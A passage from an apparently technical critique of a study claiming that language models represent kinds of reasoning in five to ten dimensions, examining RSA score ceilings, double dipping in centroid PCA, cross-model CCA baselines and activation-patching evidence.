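Together, these differences remove most of the conflict between TriForm and the in-context tasks. The hierarchy figures are harder to compare because they measure the number of directions in a map, not the dimension of the space spanned by a set of centroids. The speaker sweep conflicts most directly with the low-dimensional view, but it comes from a speech model and a concept with unusually many values.

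The reply also weakens the original claim. If the count depends on the values sampled, the criterion and the quantity being predicted, then "five to ten dimensions" describes concept RSA on 18 kinds of reasoning, not how much of a model's activation space reasoning occupies. A better test would add new kinds of reasoning, score unseen ones at each k, and measure what remains outside the subspace. Sakata and colleagues tested on unseen branches of their hierarchies, but measured only how well the subspace worked.

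## The case that the measure and the procedure make the plateau

With all 17 dimensions, Llama-3.1-8B has a concept RSA of 0.374. No arrangement of TriForm's 324 texts could score above about 0.387, so the model is already at 97% of the maximum, even though most readers would take 0.374 as a moderate match with the target table. A curve this close to its maximum has to flatten, whatever the remaining dimensions contain. The small number of kinds of reasoning in the sweep, the use of the same texts for fitting and scoring, and the influence of variance on distances could also flatten it. Yuan and Su do not report the maximum; it and the figures derived from it here are calculated from their published scores.

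### The highest possible score

Yuan and Su compare the distances between texts with the target table using Spearman's correlation, which is based on ranks. The distances are nearly all different, so each gets its own rank. The target table contains only zeros and ones, which puts the pairs into two large groups of tied ranks. This mismatch keeps the correlation below 1. The four texts about modus ponens and common divisors reached 1 only because their distances were tied as well.

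Let p be the share of pairs in which both texts have the same kind of reasoning. Divide the ranks of the distances by the number of pairs, so that they run evenly from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 1/√12. In the best case, every same-kind pair is closer together than every different-kind pair. The same-kind pairs then take the ranks from 0 to p, with a mean of p/2, and the others take the ranks from p to 1, with a mean of (1 + p)/2. The two means differ by exactly ½. To get the correlation, multiply this difference by the standard deviation of the zeros and ones, √(p(1 − p)), and divide by that of the ranks:

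ceiling = ½ · √(p(1 − p)) · √12 = √(3p(1 − p)).

In TriForm, 17 of the 323 other texts share a given text's kind of reasoning, so p = 17/323 = 1/19 and the ceiling is 0.387. This result does not depend on the distance measure, so it applies even though Yuan and Su do not name theirs.

The control subspace that Yuan and Su built from the centroids of the six forms can be used to check the formula. For form RSA, 53 of the 323 other texts share a given text's form, which gives a ceiling of 0.641. The control subspace scores just below this, between 0.626 and 0.638. Similar limits apply to other data with many ties. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives them for counts that are often zero, and warns that the coefficient may mislead without them.

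Dividing by the ceiling also makes the score easier to interpret. For a randomly chosen same-kind pair and a randomly chosen different-kind pair, the chance that the different-kind pair is further apart is (1 + score/ceiling)/2. This is 50% if distance carries no information about the kind of reasoning and 100% at the ceiling. The table gives the calculated values for the models with the highest and lowest final scores.

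| k | Llama-3.1-8B, share of ceiling | Llama-3.1-8B, chance of correct order | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling | GPT-2 XL, chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 84.3% | 51% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 85% | 92.7% | 67% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 92% | 95.8% | 75% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 95% | 97.3% | 80% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 97.6% | 82% | 91.0% |
| 14 | 96% | 98.1% | 83% | 91.5% |
| 17 | 97% | 98.4% | 84% | 91.8% |

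In Llama-3.1-8B, the last 12 dimensions add only 0.020 to the score, but at k = 5 the score could rise by at most 0.033. They therefore close 61% of the remaining gap, and the chance of a wrong order falls from 4.2% to 1.6%. The share is 48 to 56% in the Qwen and Mistral models and 33% in GPT-2 XL.

We can estimate how early the curve would flatten with no dimension mattering more than any other if we assume that all 17 dimensions separate the kinds of reasoning equally well, with independent, normally distributed scatter in each. The only free parameter is then how well a single dimension separates them, which we can set from the published score at k = 1.

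| k | Llama-3.1-8B, published | Llama-3.1-8B, equal dimensions | GPT-2 XL, published | GPT-2 XL, equal dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.368 | 0.261 | 0.319 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.383 | 0.291 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.317 | 0.382 |

If all the dimensions were equal, the curve for Llama-3.1-8B would be almost flat by k = 5, earlier than the real curve flattens. An early plateau in this score is therefore not evidence that a concept has few dimensions.

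The GPT-2 XL result is the best evidence against this argument. Its curve flattens at 84% of the ceiling, but would have reached 0.382 by k = 10 if each dimension had contributed equally, so something other than the ceiling must limit it. Both published curves also rise more slowly than the calculated ones, which is fair evidence that later dimensions contribute less to the distances than the first. This does not show that later dimensions carry less information about the kind of reasoning, because distances also depend on variance.

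A different rank correlation would not move the plateau. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a when some of the targets being compared have ties, because Spearman's correlation favours those targets. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster alternative, rho-a, which averages Spearman's correlation over random ways of breaking the ties. This advice matters for choosing between targets, but with a single target of zeros and ones, all three coefficients rise in proportion to the chance of a correct order, so the curve keeps its shape. Only the ceiling changes, to 0.150 for rho-a and 0.100 for tau-a.

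### Seventeen dimensions at most

The sweep had to end at k = 17, so it cannot show whether the concept is nearly complete at k = 10 or would keep growing if TriForm covered more kinds of reasoning.

The limit of 17 components also makes it less impressive that the first ten hold 85 to 87% of the variance, since ten of 17 equal components would hold 59%.

The measured share is still well above 59%, so the spectrum does fall. This counts against the centroids differing only by evenly spread noise. Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, applied the same procedure to 400 independent noise variables in four arbitrary groups of ten, and the three components had nearly equal variances of 10.5, 10.2 and 8.7. But noise in real activations is less even. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, the centroids of random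 groups will mostly differ along those directions too, and their spectrum will fall even when the groups don't correspond to any concept. The right comparison is therefore the spectrum that TriForm's own activations give when the groups are random.

A falling spectrum can still be broad. With 17 components, each holding 85% as much variance as the one before, the first ten would hold 86% of the total, within the published range of 85 to 87%, and the participation ratio would be 10.9. If the first ten held 8.6% each and the other seven 2% each, the ratio would be 13.0. A spectrum with a much steeper start could also match the published total, so that total is weak evidence for any particular number of dimensions.

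### Fitting and scoring on the same texts

Yuan and Su computed the centroids from all 324 texts, then measured how well the same texts separate in the subspace those centroids span. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reuse circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which the same data determine what to test and supply the result.

Centroid PCA is especially prone to the problem. Biologists call it between-group PCA and use it to compare the shapes of skulls and other bones, often with far more measurements than specimens. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain why it can separate groups that do not exist. The subspace captures all the variation between the group means, including their sampling error, but only a small part of the variation within the groups, so the groups look compact and far apart.

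They also give a formula for the size of the effect. With g groups of n specimens and D independent variables of equal variance, and no real differences between the groups, the share of the variance inside the subspace that appears to lie between groups is

D / (D + g(n − 1)).

For 18 groups of 18 texts, this figure is 93% with the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and 84% with the 1,600 of GPT-2 XL. If the data were such noise in 4,096 dimensions and the kinds of reasoning were assigned at random, a dimension sweep would give a concept RSA of about 0.27 at k = 1, 0.34 at k = 2 and 0.38 at k = 5, and then a plateau at the ceiling.

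The inflation in real activations should be much smaller, because their coordinates are correlated. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, simulated three groups of 40 with no real differences. The groups appeared to explain more than 75% of the variance in the subspace when the variables were independent, but at most about 10% when the variables had correlations taken from monkey skulls. If the activations of Llama-3.1-8B behaved like 50 independent dimensions, the formula would give 14%, but the right number of dimensions to use is unknown.

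Even modest inflation makes significance tests inside the subspace unreliable. In the same simulations, a permutation test on the full data found a significant difference about 5% of the time, as it should. Inside the subspace, virtually every test was significant once there were 60 or more variables, whether or not the variables were correlated. When Cardini and Polly placed each specimen in a subspace computed without it, the rate fell to between 15 and 25%, which is still too high.

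Yuan and Su shuffle only the target table, which would not reveal the inflation. The accuracies of their classifiers in the subspace have a related weakness, because the texts and labels used to test each classifier also helped determine the subspace.

The kinds of reasoning still appear to be distinguishable in the models, because concept RSA is significant in all five (p < 0.001) in the full activation, where nothing has been fitted to the labels. It remains uncertain how much the fit contributes to the subspace scores and to the shape of the sweep.

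### Kinds of reasoning left out of the fit

The best available evidence on this comes from Yuan and Su's tests on kinds of reasoning they had left out of the fit. They report averages over ten random splits. Their description suggests that they compared the left-out texts only with one another. If so, the ceiling depends on how many kinds they left out, because with fewer kinds, a larger share of the pairs contains two texts of the same kind. The percentages in the table are shares of the calculated ceiling.

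| Kinds left out | Ceiling | GPT-2 XL | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.39 (48%) | 0.42 (52%) | 0.41 (51%) |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.35 (55%) | 0.38 (60%) | 0.37 (58%) |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.28 (53%) | 0.33 (62%) | 0.31 (58%) |

Relative to the ceiling, the scores do not fall as more kinds are left out, and in all three models they are slightly higher with nine kinds left out than with three. The decline in the raw scores, which Yuan and Su describe as "graceful degradation", therefore need not mean that the subspace generalises worse when it is based on fewer kinds.

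The level of the held-out scores is less encouraging. At k = 10, Llama-3.1-8B reaches 95% of the ceiling on kinds of reasoning that helped to determine the subspace, but only 51 to 58% on new ones. The subspace's advantage over the full activation also shrinks when each score is compared with its own ceiling. Yuan and Su compare the raw scores, and in most cases the held-out scores are at least twice the full-space scores of 0.10 to 0.20. But the full-space scores have a lower ceiling, 0.387, and reach 26% of it in GPT-2 XL, 43% in Llama-3.1-8B and 52% in Mistral-7B. On new kinds of reasoning, the subspace clearly helps in GPT-2 XL and helps somewhat in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral-7B, with three kinds left out, it does no better than the full activation.

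The gap between fitted and new kinds has two plausible explanations. The fit may have exaggerated the separation of the texts it used, which would support the view that the procedure shapes the curve. Alternatively, the new kinds may differ from one another along directions that the subspace lacks, as new speakers did in HuBERT, and this would support the view that the concept has more dimensions. Scoring new texts of the fitted kinds would distinguish the two explanations, because those texts should need no new directions. Yuan and Su do not report such a test.

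Some details of the held-out tests also need checking:

- The paper does not say what k was with nine kinds left out. Its printed function asks for ten components by default and cannot run on nine centroids.
- For nine kinds left out, the text gives a range of 0.28 to 0.40 for concept RSA, but the highest value in the accompanying table, which covers three of the five models, is 0.33.
- The paper compares classifier accuracy on the left-out kinds with a chance level of 5.6%, or one in 18. If the classifier chose only among the left-out kinds, chance would be 33% for three kinds, 17% for six and 11% for nine. The reported accuracies for three kinds, 38 to 45%, would then be only slightly better than guessing.

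### Components with little variance

Centroid PCA ranks components by variance, and distances, like CKA, give more weight to components with more variance. A late component can therefore separate the kinds of reasoning well but hardly affect the score.

A component can look unimportant in a sweep merely because its variance is small. Suppose a large component has a variance of 10 between kinds of reasoning and 10 within them, while a small one has 1 between and 0.1 within. The chance that a different-kind pair is further apart than a same-kind pair is 61% on the large component alone and 81% on the small one alone. A sweep would add the large component first, and adding the small one would raise the chance only from 61% to 65%. If the researcher first divided each component by its standard deviation within kinds, the chance using both would be 83%.

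This could explain why GPT-2 XL flattens below its ceiling. Its last seven components have too little variance to change the distances much. Yuan and Su don't report the scatter within kinds along each component or classifier accuracy at different values of k, so it is unknown whether these components separate the kinds of reasoning well for their size. A classifier would be more informative than distances here because it can give a small component a large weight.

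### A sweep that could separate the explanations

A better sweep needs many more kinds of reasoning. A hundred kinds would allow up to 99 dimensions, far beyond the present plateau. But with 18 texts per kind, a hundred kinds would also lower the ceiling for a target of zeros and ones to 0.17. Raw scores from the two benchmarks would then not be comparable, so the results should be given as the chance of a correct order or as a share of the ceiling.

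The target should also be graded. TriForm sorts its kinds of reasoning into five domains, such as logic and arithmetic. A table with 0 for the same kind, 1 for different kinds in the same domain and 2 for different domains would raise the score's ceiling from 0.39 to 0.70. In general, the ceiling is √(1 − Σpᵢ³), where the pᵢ are the shares of pairs at each level of the target. More importantly, the score could then reflect dimensions that rearrange the kinds after they have separated. Human ratings of how similar two pieces of reasoning are would be better still, because a target without ties has a ceiling of 1.

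Scoring should use unseen texts at every k. Schütt and colleagues require this for any model with fitted parameters and suggest five folds when there are 40 or more conditions. With 100 kinds of reasoning, each fold would fit the subspace on 80 and test it on 20. A second split should hold out some texts from the kinds used in the fit. Each instance appears in all six forms, and this split should keep the six together so that the test doesn't include reworded copies of texts used in the fit.

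The same applies to the shuffled control. The researcher should assign whole instances to random kinds, recompute the centroids and the subspace, and repeat the entire sweep. Keeping each instance's six forms together keeps the design balanced, so differences between prose and code do not enter the random centroids. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* similarly combines held-out data with shuffling for recordings from the visual cortex. It finds principal components on four fifths of the data, measures their variance on the remaining fifth, and compares each value with 10,000 versions in which the cell identities in the test data are shuffled.

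Adding texts would reduce the problem but not remove it. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models* found that spurious group differences shrink considerably as groups grow. For independent noise with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, ten times as many texts per kind would lower the spurious share of variance from 93% to 56%.

Finally, the researcher should score every k twice, once with ordinary distances and once after dividing each component by its standard deviation within kinds, estimated from the fitted texts. Each explanation predicts a different result:

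| Explanation of the plateau | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The concept has few dimensions | On unseen texts, the curve flattens at about the same k with 18 or 100 kinds, with either target and with either way of measuring distance |
| The score is near its ceiling | The curve flattens for the target of zeros and ones but keeps rising for the graded target |
| There are too few kinds of reasoning | The plateau moves to a higher k as kinds are added |
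| The fit creates the separation | Refitting on shuffled labels gives a similar curve on the fitted texts, and scores on new texts of the same kinds are much lower |
| Small components have too little weight | The curve keeps rising after the components are standardised |

More than one of these results could occur together. Some of this work can be done with the existing TriForm texts. Fitting a subspace on two of the three instances of each kind would leave 108 unseen texts for scoring, with a ceiling of 0.37. The shuffled control and the graded target need no new texts.

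## Whether different models share the same few dimensions

If reasoning occupies only five to ten dimensions, separately trained models should agree closely in those dimensions and much less in later ones. If it occupies more, the agreement should continue past the plateau. But agreement could also be high if the plateau is an artifact of the measure and the procedure, because the same texts and the same 18 labels determine every model's subspace. Yuan and Su report strong agreement between five models in ten dimensions, and some of it follows from the shared labels alone.

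### TriForm's ten pairs of models

Yuan and Su projected all 324 texts onto each model's ten-dimensional subspace, at that model's best layer, and compared the models in pairs. Their CCA score uses the positions of the 324 texts. Their centroid RSA correlates the 153 distances between the 18 centroids in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

| Pair | Mean CCA | Centroid RSA |
|---|---|---|
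| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.77 |

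The two Qwen models, which come from the same developer, agree most. The four pairs that include GPT-2 XL agree least, averaging a CCA of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for the other five pairs from different families. Yuan and Su conclude that the subspace is universal. They report these scores only for k = 10, so the table doesn't show whether the agreement weakens after the plateau.

### How shared labels raise CCA

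Applying an invertible linear map to either subspace doesn't change the CCA result, so CCA doesn't measure how far apart a model places two kinds of reasoning or in which direction. It measures only how well the positions in one subspace predict those in the other. Two subspaces that encode the same labels will predict each other to some extent, even if the models arrange the kinds of reasoning in unrelated ways.

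Suppose that all texts of one kind sit exactly on their centroid. Each coordinate of a subspace is then a list of 18 values, one per kind, and these centred lists form a space of 17 dimensions. Each model's subspace takes up ten of them, and since 10 + 10 is three more than 17, the two subspaces must have at least three dimensions in common. CCA gives each of these three a correlation of exactly 1. If the two subspaces are otherwise random, the mean squared correlation is k/17, the chance level given earlier for 18 centroids:

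| k | Dimensions that must coincide | Mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 14 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 17 | 17 | 1 |

At k = 10, the root mean square correlation expected by chance is 0.77, but the mean correlation, which Yuan and Su appear to report, is about 0.69. By this calculation, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 0.79, are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the two Qwen models are about three quarters of the way. In a cross-model sweep over k, CCA scores would also keep rising until they reached 1 at k = 17, whatever the models had in common.

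Real texts scatter around their centroids, which lowers the baseline. The concept RSA scores give a rough estimate of this scatter. If the scatter is the same in all ten dimensions, the kind of reasoning accounts for about 59% of the variance in GPT-2 XL's subspace and 73% in Llama's. If the scatter in one model is also unrelated to the scatter in the other, every correlation is multiplied by √(0.59 × 0.73) ≈ 0.66. The baseline for this pair is then about 0.45.

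The same factor also sets an upper limit on the score. Two models that arranged the 18 kinds identically but scattered the texts independently would reach only 0.66. The published score is 0.79, and all ten pairs exceed the limit calculated for them this way. The smaller components may separate the kinds better than the distances indicate. The models may also represent differences between texts of the same kind similarly, such as differences in length or in the numbers they contain. In that case, the CCA score partly measures similarity in something other than reasoning.

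A better baseline would shuffle whole kinds of reasoning in one model, so that its modus ponens texts are paired with, for example, the other model's mental rotation texts. Shuffling all 324 texts individually would make the baseline far too easy to beat, since it gives a mean squared correlation of only 10/323 ≈ 0.03. Yuan and Su report neither baseline.

### Distances between centroids

The centroid RSA is stronger evidence because the labels determine which texts belong together, but not whether modus ponens lies closer to the contrapositive or to set intersection. Randomly pairing the kinds in one model with those in the other gives an average correlation of zero at every k, so scores of 0.77 to 0.93 mean that the models arrange the 18 kinds in similar ways.

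The similarity could still have a superficial cause. A program generated the texts, and some kinds of reasoning may need longer texts or a more distinctive vocabulary than others. Suppose that length is one of the ten dimensions in both models, and that the other nine have equal variance and are unrelated between the models. With squared distances and normally distributed centroids, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.50 if it accounted for 25% of the variance, and 0.77 if it accounted for 38%. Yuan and Su describe a target table based on token count and two other surface statistics, which could help rule this out, but they report no scores for it.

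Centroid RSA also gives little information about how many dimensions the models share, because large components dominate the distances. In the previous section's spectrum, each component holds 85% as much variance as the one before. With that spectrum, two models that shared only the first four of ten components would score 0.76, and two that shared the first seven would score 0.93. The published range is therefore compatible with four to seven shared dimensions, or with partial agreement across all ten.

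### Agreement at 20, 100 and 500 dimensions

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between models using different numbers of dimensions, though for whole representations rather than the subspace of one concept. They compared 19 language models and 25 vision models on captioned photographs. For each model, they kept the first 20, 100 or 500 principal components and whitened them. They used 10,000 items to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of models. On 10,000 other items, they measured the cosine between the step from one item to another in one model and the same step in the other model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

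Because whitening gives all dimensions equal weight, this score is close to the mean CCA between the two subspaces, measured on unseen data. Multiplying it by the number of dimensions gives a total, and the differences between totals show roughly how well the added dimensions agree. The last two columns list these values.

| Pairs of models | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | Dimensions 21–100 only | Dimensions 101–500 only |
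|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Two vision models | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Dimensions 21 to 100 agree between language models as well as the first 20 do, and the next 400 agree only somewhat less. Untrained networks score near zero, so the architecture doesn't explain this agreement. Text length doesn't explain it either, because after whitening it counts as only one dimension among hundreds. This is strong evidence that language models share far more than ten dimensions.

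Captions differ in many ways at once, so their high dimension is weak evidence about a single concept. Shang and colleagues ran a more relevant test by repeating the comparison on centroids for thousands of object categories, such as dog and mammal. The score between language models at 500 dimensions rose from 0.73 to 0.91. If the models had shared only ten of the 500 dimensions, the score would have been about 0.02. Object category is one concept in the sense used here, but it has thousands of values instead of TriForm's 18. The result supports the view that the number of shared dimensions depends heavily on how many values the researcher samples. The comparison did not test whether agreement would stop after a few dimensions for a concept with few values.

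*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* also found large shared subspaces, but between layers of the same model rather than between different models. The models had to name each of 1,854 everyday objects from its description. For each model, the researchers looked for directions shared by the middle and late layers, using generalised CCA, which extends CCA to more than two sets of data. They kept a direction if its alignment exceeded the 95th percentile of the values obtained after shuffling the objects separately in each layer.

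This left 1,180 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B, 1,250 in Llama-3.1 8B and between 1,221 and 1,537 in three Qwen2.5 models. With 1,854 objects the maximum is 1,853, so the counts are 64 to 83% of the maximum. Models can have similar counts without sharing directions. Agreement between layers of the same model is also much easier to obtain than agreement between models, because each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives and so passes most of that activation on.

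The researchers also tried fixed sizes from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. The layers aligned almost perfectly at sizes up to 1,024 but much less well at 2,048. They attribute the drop to directions that depend more on context, but it may simply occur because 1,854 objects cannot determine 2,048 independent directions.

### Shifts caused by context

Hu and colleagues used prediction to test whether models agree. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. A word's shift is the difference between its activations in the neutral prompt and in one of the others.

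The predicted shift for a word in Llama-3.1-8B is a weighted average of Llama's shifts for other words. Each weight is the similarity between that other word's shift and the target word's shift in Qwen2.5-7B. If "winter" shifts much like "summer" in Qwen, the shift of "summer" in Llama contributes heavily to the prediction for "winter". The method does not fit a map between the two models, so it cannot benefit from the flexibility of CCA.

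They used 80% of the words for the averages and tested the predictions on the other 20%. The predictions matched the size and direction of the real shifts better than chance in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B, at all three depths they tried. Predictions with shuffled similarities stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the models share some of the structure in how context changes a word's activation. It doesn't show that the structure is low-dimensional, because the similarities use the full activation and the leading direction holds only 7 to 15% of the variance in the shifts.

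Hu and colleagues also tested whether similar vocabulary could explain the agreement between models. Using a version of CKA corrected for chance, they found scores above 0.7 for most pairs of models at matching depths. The scores were significantly lower when they assigned words to the wrong contexts or compared the language models with fixed word vectors based on co-occurrence, so word statistics alone do not account for the agreement in that study. Yuan and Su could run the same comparison on TriForm by computing the 18 centroids from fixed word vectors and correlating the distances between them with each model's.

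### Low agreement overall, high agreement in a subspace

Two models can differ in most respects and still agree on one concept. Suppose that the kind of reasoning takes up ten dimensions with a variance of 1, arranged identically in both models. Everything else takes up ten dimensions with a variance of 5, which are unrelated between the models. CKA is 1 in the concept subspace, but in the full space it is

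(10 × 1²) / (10 × 1² + 10 × 5²) = 10/260 = 0.04.

The concept holds a sixth of the variance, but CKA squares the variances, so it has almost no influence on the overall score.

CKA can just as easily be higher in the full space than in the subspace. If the models' representations matched in everything except the kind of reasoning, CKA would be 250/260 = 0.96 in the full space and 0 in the subspace. In TriForm, the form of a text dominates the full space, and separately trained models may well represent the difference between Python code and French prose in similar ways. Yuan and Su do not compare the models in the full space, so it is unknown whether the models' similarity in the ten dimensions is unusually high.

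A constant offset can also hide agreement between models. Shang and colleagues compared the positions of the same caption in two language models and found an average cosine of only 0.36 with each model's mean activation included. The steps between captions had a cosine of 0.73 because subtracting one activation from another removes the mean.

They also divided the aligned space into the directions on which the models agree most and those on which they agree least. A classifier identified the contents of photographs more accurately from the first group than from the same number of directions in the second. At least in vision models, then, the directions that models share carry more information about what a photograph shows than the others.

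### Convergence and its critics

Yuan and Su present their cross-model scores as evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks' representations converge on a common statistical model of reality as the networks grow, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The hypothesis predicts that agreement rises with size, so high agreement between a few models is not enough to support it. GPT-2 XL has the lowest scores in TriForm, as the hypothesis would predict for the smallest model, but it is also the oldest and learned from different data.

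Hu and colleagues compared the context shifts of Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable of their 23 models, with those of other models. Agreement, measured with CKA, had a correlation of 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant. They caution that more capable models may also have had better training data.

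Most of the recent criticism concerns agreement between vision and language models. The correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues applied to CKA also weakened the trend for Procrustes distance, whose correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They propose that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the distances between them. This weaker claim is also disputed. According to Shang and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement on nearest neighbours declines substantially in larger evaluations too.

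These results are consistent with the high scores between language models. In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, agreement at 500 dimensions was 0.73 between two language models but 0.31 between a language model and a vision model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share semantic structure but calls the Platonic explanation for it unmotivated. It argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over the world, because such a distribution is not a representation.

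A simpler explanation is that the models had similar training data. Shang and colleagues note that most of the language models they compared learned from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and that complete independence is impossible for models of this scale. Agreement between such models could reflect the structure of the world, or only the texts they have in common.

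## Whether dimensions past the plateau affect what the model does

Similarity scores measure how activations are arranged, not how a model uses them. A dimension can add little to the distances between texts and still strongly influence the output, so a flat score does not show that the dimensions past the plateau have little effect. If a concept takes only five to ten dimensions, changing the later ones should barely affect the output. If the concept extends further, or if the score gives too little weight to the later dimensions, changing them could matter. Researchers test this by changing part of an activation while the model runs and observing how its predictions change.

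### Patching and removal

Let B be a table whose k rows are the directions of a subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation h by BᵀB projects it onto the subspace. Patching gives a target activation the source's coordinates in the subspace and leaves the rest alone:

h_patched = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target).

Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace:

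h_removed = h − BᵀBh.

In the three-centroid example, animal is at (1, 3) and plant is at (7, 3). Patching the diagonal part of plant into animal gives (4, 6), which has plant's position along the diagonal and animal's position across it. Removing the diagonal part from animal gives (−1, 1), which is at 0 along the diagonal. The three centroids lie between 2.8 and 11.3, so removal pushes the activation outside its usual range. Replacing the diagonal part with its average over all texts would avoid this.

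Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to first order, to the effect of patching all of it. If w is the gradient of the output (how fast it changes as the activation moves in each direction), the contribution of direction bᵢ is

(w · bᵢ) × (bᵢ · (h_source − h_target)).

A similarity score depends only on differences between activations. Suppose that swapping one kind of reasoning for another moves the activation by 10 along the first component and by 1 along the twelfth. If the output changes by 0.1 per unit along the first and by 2 per unit along the twelfth, the first component changes the output by 1 and the twelfth changes it by 2. But the first adds 100 to the squared distance between the activations, while the twelfth adds only 1.

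### TriForm's interventions

Yuan and Su patched the last token's activation between different forms of the same reasoning. For example, they replaced ten coordinates in the run on the mathematical version of modus ponens with those from the run on the English version. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens in the unchanged run were still among the ten most likely after the swap. The table gives the average percentage that remained.

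| Model | Concept subspace, k = 10 | Published 95% interval | Top 10 variance directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90.4 | 82–89 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.2 | 87–90 | 59.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 87–90 | 63.2 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.5 | 91–94 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 89–92 | 64.1 | 46.5 |

Swapping ten random directions left about 99% of the tokens unchanged. Yuan and Su explain that random directions carry almost no structured information, so swapping them has no effect. They say the concept subspace carries information that is compatible across forms, while the top variance directions mostly carry form, which clashes with the rest of the text. They conclude that the ten concept dimensions are "causally sufficient" for reasoning across forms.

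The overlap scores don't show that the model uses the concept subspace, because an intervention that changed nothing would score 100%. Random directions score highest because ten of them contain almost none of the difference between two activations, so swapping them changes little. The source and target texts also express the same reasoning. If the ten concept dimensions carry only that reasoning, their coordinates are nearly equal in the two texts and swapping them also changes little, so a high score is expected whether or not the model uses the subspace. The advantage over the top variance directions is good evidence that the forms agree in the concept subspace, which the low form RSA had already indicated.

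Using the next token as the output is another weakness. TriForm's texts include their conclusions, so the next token comes after the reasoning is finished and may depend little on the kind of reasoning.

All five overlaps for the concept subspace lie above their published confidence intervals. Yuan and Su compute the intervals by resampling the kinds of reasoning and averaging, which should give an interval around the reported mean. The means and intervals probably come from different layers or pairs of forms. For Mistral-7B, the overlaps of 95.5% and 55.7% reappear in a breakdown by domain that covers only English to mathematics. The five domain values for the concept subspace average 95.0% rather than 95.5%. The mismatch between means and intervals does not affect the ranking, because the lower end of every interval is at least 17 percentage points above the result for the top variance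 directions.

Removal is better evidence that the model uses the subspace. Yuan and Su measured how much removing directions changed the predicted next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the ten concept directions gave values from 0.054 in Mistral-7B to 0.430 in GPT-2 XL. In natural units, 0.054 is equivalent to an even split between two tokens becoming 66 to 34, and 0.430 to it becoming 88 to 12. Removing only five form directions gave 0.70 to 2.02, which is 1.6 times the effect of the concept directions in GPT-2 XL and 14 to 21 times in the other models.

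The larger effect of form is not surprising, because Python code and French prose have very different next tokens. Some of that effect may also come from the removal formula, which deletes the average activation along with the differences between texts. Yuan and Su don't report the effect of removing ten random directions, so it is unclear how much of the concept subspace's smaller effect is specific to that subspace. They also used only k = 10 in these experiments, so the results don't show whether components 11 to 17 influence the output.

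### Swapping in a different concept

A sharper test would patch in activations from a prompt that uses a different kind of reasoning and check whether the output changes to match. The texts would have to stop before their conclusions. For example, a modus ponens prompt could be "If it rains then the ground is wet. It rains. Therefore", and the contrapositive prompt could replace the second sentence with "The ground is not wet." If the ten dimensions carry the kind of reasoning, patching them from the second prompt into the first should make the model more likely to conclude that it does not rain. A patch with no effect would then score zero, as it does in the patching test by Tang and colleagues, which measures how much of a corrupted run's lost accuracy is restored by patching the task subspace.

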